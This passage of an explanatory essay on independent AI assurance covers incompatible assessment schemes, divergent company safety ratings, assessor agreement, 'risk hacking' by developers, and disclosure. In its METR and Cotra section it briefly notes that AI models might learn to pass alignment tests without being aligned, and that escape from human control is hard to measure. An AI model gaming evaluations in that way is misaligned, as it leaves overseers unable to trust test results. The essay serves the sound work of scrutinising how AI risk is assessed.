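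Applying limits also requires experts. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A threshold is meant to settle in advance when a company must respond, but the reviewers couldn't be sure whether the models had crossed this one.

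In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) objects to relying on judgement that outsiders can't inspect. She points out that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that others could clearly verify or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Good results on alignment tests may show only that training taught the models to pass them. Reviewers therefore have to rely partly on experience and intuition, and readers need to see the evidence to judge whether that intuition is sound.

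Assessors often can't reach an overall verdict without a common scheme. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access to private data, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

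## What does the lack of a common scheme do to the value of assurance?

Suppose the developers of the two hiring tools each hire an assessor. Tool A passes an assessment of security and privacy, and Tool B passes an assessment of age discrimination. Both developers can advertise an independent assessment, but the employer has learned nothing about Tool A's fairness or Tool B's security. A regulator can't infer that either tool is lawful, and an insurer can't infer that the two will lead to similar claims.

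The White House accord of September 2026 calls on AI developers to have outsiders check their safeguards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do this or what independence requires. Two developers could therefore easily keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai's own assurance firm would probably get more business from stricter rules, but the accord does leave both questions open.

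A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026). The group warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important causes of risk, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its companion piece, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, adds that it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, and that there is little agreement about the key risks.

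Without a common scheme, assurance loses value because buyers can't compare results, nobody has to accept another assessor's result, and a company can choose the method that makes its system look best.

### Ratings that disagree

Several groups publish safety ratings of AI companies. Stelling and colleagues, who graded twelve companies' safety frameworks in 2025, sorted their 65 criteria into four groups and gave each group a quarter of the total weight. These are the five highest overall scores, in percent. The last column is the average of the first three groups, without governance:

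| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall | Without governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34 | 29 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 | 33 |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24 | 20 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21 | 23 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 20 | 23 |

Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point, mainly because of governance. OpenAI would lead if governance had less than about 19% of the weight and the other groups shared the rest equally. Both 15% and 25% are reasonable weights for governance. Without governance, Meta and Google DeepMind would overtake G42. The researchers disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped to write G42's framework.

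Raters also disagree because they look at different things. Stelling and colleagues put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also ranked Google DeepMind higher. Stelling and colleagues explain that they graded only the commitments in the frameworks, where Meta was more specific, while the other two also considered things like safety research. Google DeepMind's two scores of 20% match only by coincidence, since they measure different things. An investor who asks which company is safer will get opposite answers, even if none of the raters is wrong. Sustainability raters disagree for similar reasons.

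None of this shows which company's AI is least dangerous. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework contains certain commitments, not whether those commitments are good. A company could earn points for defining a capability threshold even if it set the threshold too high to catch a dangerous model. The scores also go out of date. Anthropic's score is for the May 2025 version of its framework, which the company replaced in February 2026.

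### Do assessors agree with each other?

A better test would have several teams assess the same AI system, each with its own scheme, and compare their overall verdicts. No such study seems to have been published. In a few studies, several people applied the same scheme, and their agreement ranged from poor to very good.

*MedSkillAudit* (2026) had two experts rate 75 add-ons for AI agents that do medical research. The experts gave the same verdict on release for only 37% of them, and were within one rank of each other for 75%. An automated auditor matched the experts' consensus exactly for only 29%.

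Two assessors did better in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), where they graded the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They agreed exactly on 60% of 30 grades and differed by more than one level only once. Most disagreements arose when a developer had described a control in writing but no separate evidence supported it. For example, the documentation might mention a scan for vulnerabilities without evidence that new code has to pass it. The study gave ambiguous cases the lower score, a rule that other assessors could adopt without agreeing on any weights.

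Raters agreed most in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a study of threats to a system that lets AI agents make payments. Eight raters from universities and industry practised on two examples, then answered 21 narrow questions about each threat. The researchers used a formula to convert the answers into severity bands, so the raters never chose an overall rating themselves. Two raters' answers led to the same band 92% of the time.

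These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the scales differ and people sometimes agree by chance. Two assessors who each picked one of four grades at random would agree a quarter of the time. But it makes sense that people agree more easily on narrow questions than on an overall verdict, and a fixed formula then removes any dispute about how to combine the answers.

High agreement among assessors doesn't show that their formula is right, though. If eight assessors all averaged the hiring tools' scores, they would agree that Tool A is less risky, but if they all took the maximum, they would agree that Tool B is.

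### Will anyone else accept the result?

If a customer or regulator rejects an assessor's result, the developer has to pay for another assessment. Suppose an assessment costs €50,000 and a developer needs a separate one in each of four countries. A large company could easily afford the €200,000, but a small one might have to stay out of some of those markets.

The usual remedy is accreditation, in which a national body checks that assessors are competent and impartial. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation service, is developing it for organisations that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditation should make foreign customers more willing to accept these certificates. But the certificates cover how a company manages AI, not how risky each of its systems is, so Tool A's developer could hold one despite the age gap.

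The UK government described the quality of AI assurance services as "currently unclear" in its September 2025 roadmap. Certifications in AI assurance skills exist, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

The government considered three ways to improve quality: certifying or registering individual assessors, certifying processes such as bias audits, and accrediting assurance firms. It thought the first had the most potential in the near term. Best practice is still emerging, so certifying processes "may risk inferring consensus where it does not exist". An official quality mark for one risk aggregation rule would likewise make the choice of rule look settled. But better training for assessors won't make their results comparable, because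 qualified assessors can still reach different verdicts.

California has also started by regulating the assessors. Two laws signed in September 2026 set criteria for independent verification organisations and require a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). From that date, only registered auditors may carry out the audits that the laws cover. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that separate Californian rules could add to regulatory fragmentation while national and international standards are still developing.

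That would be a bigger problem if California also set its own standards for the content of an audit. The governor asked a group of experts to recommend in November whether the state should have standards for what counts as an adequate AI audit (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*).

### Risk hacking

Gil Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for choosing whichever interpretation gives the lowest risk. A company can do this without falsifying anything. It is a particular concern under the AI Act, which leaves many risk assessments to the companies themselves.

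One such choice is which event the probability refers to. A chatbot company can report the chance of harm per conversation, which is nearly always tiny, instead of the chance of any harm in a year. Measuring each use separately also makes it easy to miss small harms that accumulate. In Gil Gasiola and colleagues' example, a single social media post may barely affect someone's mental health, while thousands of posts affect it a lot.

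Another choice is how to treat uncertainty. Suppose a company tests a health chatbot in 10,000 conversations and finds no dangerous advice. It could report an estimated rate of zero, or it could report the highest rate the tests don't rule out, which is about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. If people have 20 million conversations with the chatbot each year, the higher rate would mean dangerous advice in about 6,000 of them.

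The choice of estimate also affects how much testing the company does. If a regulator accepts the observed rate, 100 clean conversations are as good as 10,000, since both give a rate of zero. If the regulator uses the upper limit, one of the options Gil Gasiola and colleagues describe, 100 clean conversations give a rate of about 3%, and the company has a strong reason to test more.

A company can also choose the scale and the rule. Tool A's fairness grade depends on whether the scale ends at an age gap of 8 or 16 percentage points, and its overall score depends on whether the assessor takes the average or the maximum:

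| Tool A's overall score | Scale ends at 8 points | Scale ends at 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| Maximum | 5 | 3 |

If the highest acceptable score were 3, Tool A would pass in three of the four cases. A buyer who sees only one of these scores can't tell that the developer had a choice.

Gil Gasiola and colleagues propose requiring estimates under several interpretations, which would show the buyer all four scores. Making companies fix their metrics and thresholds before testing, as the AI Act will for high-risk systems, also helps. But neither safeguard stops a company from shopping for a lenient assessor. If each assessor independently has a 20% chance of passing an unacceptable system, a company that hires three and publishes only the best result has a 49% chance of getting a pass for such a system.

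Assessors may also feel pressure to be lenient. Many are small and could become financially dependent on the companies they assess, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a US federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, with industry fees funding the work. The federation argues that AI safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors they have chosen. That is slightly overstated, since groups like SaferAI rate companies without being hired by them, though they usually have to work from public documents.

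If a neutral body assigned assessors, companies could not shop for a favorable one, though they could still set lenient criteria. A cheaper safeguard would be to make companies disclose every assessment they commission, including those they stop early, so that readers could see any failures as well as the passes.

### What an insurer can do with a pass

Insurers have a simpler aggregation problem than regulators. They pay every claim in money, so they don't need to decide how bad discrimination is compared with a leak. They need to know how often each kind of system leads to a claim and how much the claims cost. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* reports that some insurers already consider assurance when deciding on coverage.

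An assessment is useful to an insurer if systems that pass it lead to fewer claims. Suppose hiring tools that pass a strict assessment have a 1% chance of a €100,000 claim each year, and those that pass a lenient one have a 3% chance. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, fair premiums would be €1,000 and €3,000. An insurer that covers equal numbers of both kinds of tool, but can't tell the assessments apart, has to charge everyone €2,000.

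Developers who paid for the strict assessment are then overcharged by €1,000, and some may go without insurance. As they leave, the average claim rate among the remaining customers rises, and so does the premium. Developers also have less reason to choose the strict assessment next time. If the insurer can't estimate the claim rate at all, it could charge a large safety margin or exclude AI losses from the policy.

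Over time, an insurer could learn from claims which assessments predict losses, and offer discounts for those assessments. This might separate good assessments from bad ones better than any debate about weights. But the discounts would reward only the prevention of losses that lead to claims. If most rejected older applicants never find out that Tool A ranked them lower, the insurer has little reason to care whether an assessor measured the age gap.

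### Why several methods may protect better than one

A common scheme would reduce these losses, but it would also have drawbacks. A single score can hide a severe harm, as Tool A's average does. Developers can also tune their systems to score well without making them safer. And if everyone used one scheme, its mistakes would affect every assessment.

Suppose 100 AI systems have the same hidden flaw, and any assessment method has a 20% chance of being unable to detect it. If every assessor uses one common method, there is a 20% chance that all 100 systems pass. If assessors instead use five independent methods, each on 20 systems, the expected number of passes is 20 in both cases, but the chance that nobody finds the flaw falls from 20% to 0.03%. Once one assessor reports the flaw, the others know what to look for.

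Testing the same system with more than one method also helps. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, explains in a report on third-party assessments that outsiders who use a different method can check whether a developer's safety conclusions hold up. With two independent methods, the chance that both miss the flaw is 4%. Two methods that rely on the same benchmark would be less independent and so give less protection.

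This is a strong argument for variety, but it depends on who chooses the method. With five methods, there is a 67% chance that at least one can't detect the flaw. A developer that knows which one can hire an assessor who uses it, so the flaw is more likely to go undetected than under a single common method. Variety protects the public only if the developer doesn't get to choose the method, or has to publish results from several.

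It also works only if assessors share what they find. If five assessors keep their reports confidential and use incompatible terms for the same flaw, four of them could each take months to discover what the fifth already knew. To avoid this, they need to describe hazards and tests in terms the others can understand, but they don't need a common score.

### What an assurance statement can still support

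Without a common scheme, an assessor can still support a narrow claim, such as "version 3 of this tool met these criteria in these tests on this date". A buyer can compare results from two assessors who ran the same test in the same way, even if they then aggregated those results differently. A developer can track one system over time if the assessor keeps the method fixed. None of this supports a claim that a system is safe in general, or that it is less risky than one that passed a different assessment.

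NTIA's *Independent Evaluations*, part of a US government report on AI accountability, mentions a suggestion that audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions, because auditors might be liable for false assurance. Where there are no agreed standards, an audit may have to weigh several factors instead, and NTIA considers it especially important in such cases to disclose the scope and methods. For Tool A, a useful report would disclose at least the following:

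| Disclosure | What it might contain for Tool A |
|---|---|
| Hazards covered and left out | Tests for age and sex discrimination, but not for disability |
| Criteria and their date | No dimension may score 5, a limit fixed before the tests |
| Who set the criteria, and who paid | The developer did both |
| Separate scores and the rule used | Scores of 2, 5, 2 and 2, so the tool fails, although its average is 2.75 |
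| Sensitivity to the weights | Less risky than Tool B if fairness has under a third of the weight, and riskier if it has over half |

Readers who prefer another rule can use the fourth row to apply it themselves. The last row is possible only because someone has scored both tools on the same scales. An assessor who has seen only Tool A can instead report which weights would push Tool A's total over the limit.

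Desai adds that readers need to know whether the assessor had the right expertise and enough access to evidence, and whether it has other business with the developer. If an assessor helped design the safeguards it is now checking, a buyer should treat a favourable report with caution. The report should also separate how carefully the developer worked from how well the system performs, because a developer can follow every recommended step and still end up with an age gap of 8 percentage points. Kim and colleagues have assessors rate both.

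Some of this information may be confidential, in which case the assessor can list the important evidence it had to leave out, as METR did for Anthropic. Employers are unlikely to read all the information for every product they buy, so a short verdict on the first page is reasonable, as long as it names the use, the criteria and the most serious problem. For Tool A, the verdict could be "Not acceptable for ranking job applicants under the developer's own criteria, because it ranks older applicants lower than equally qualified younger ones."
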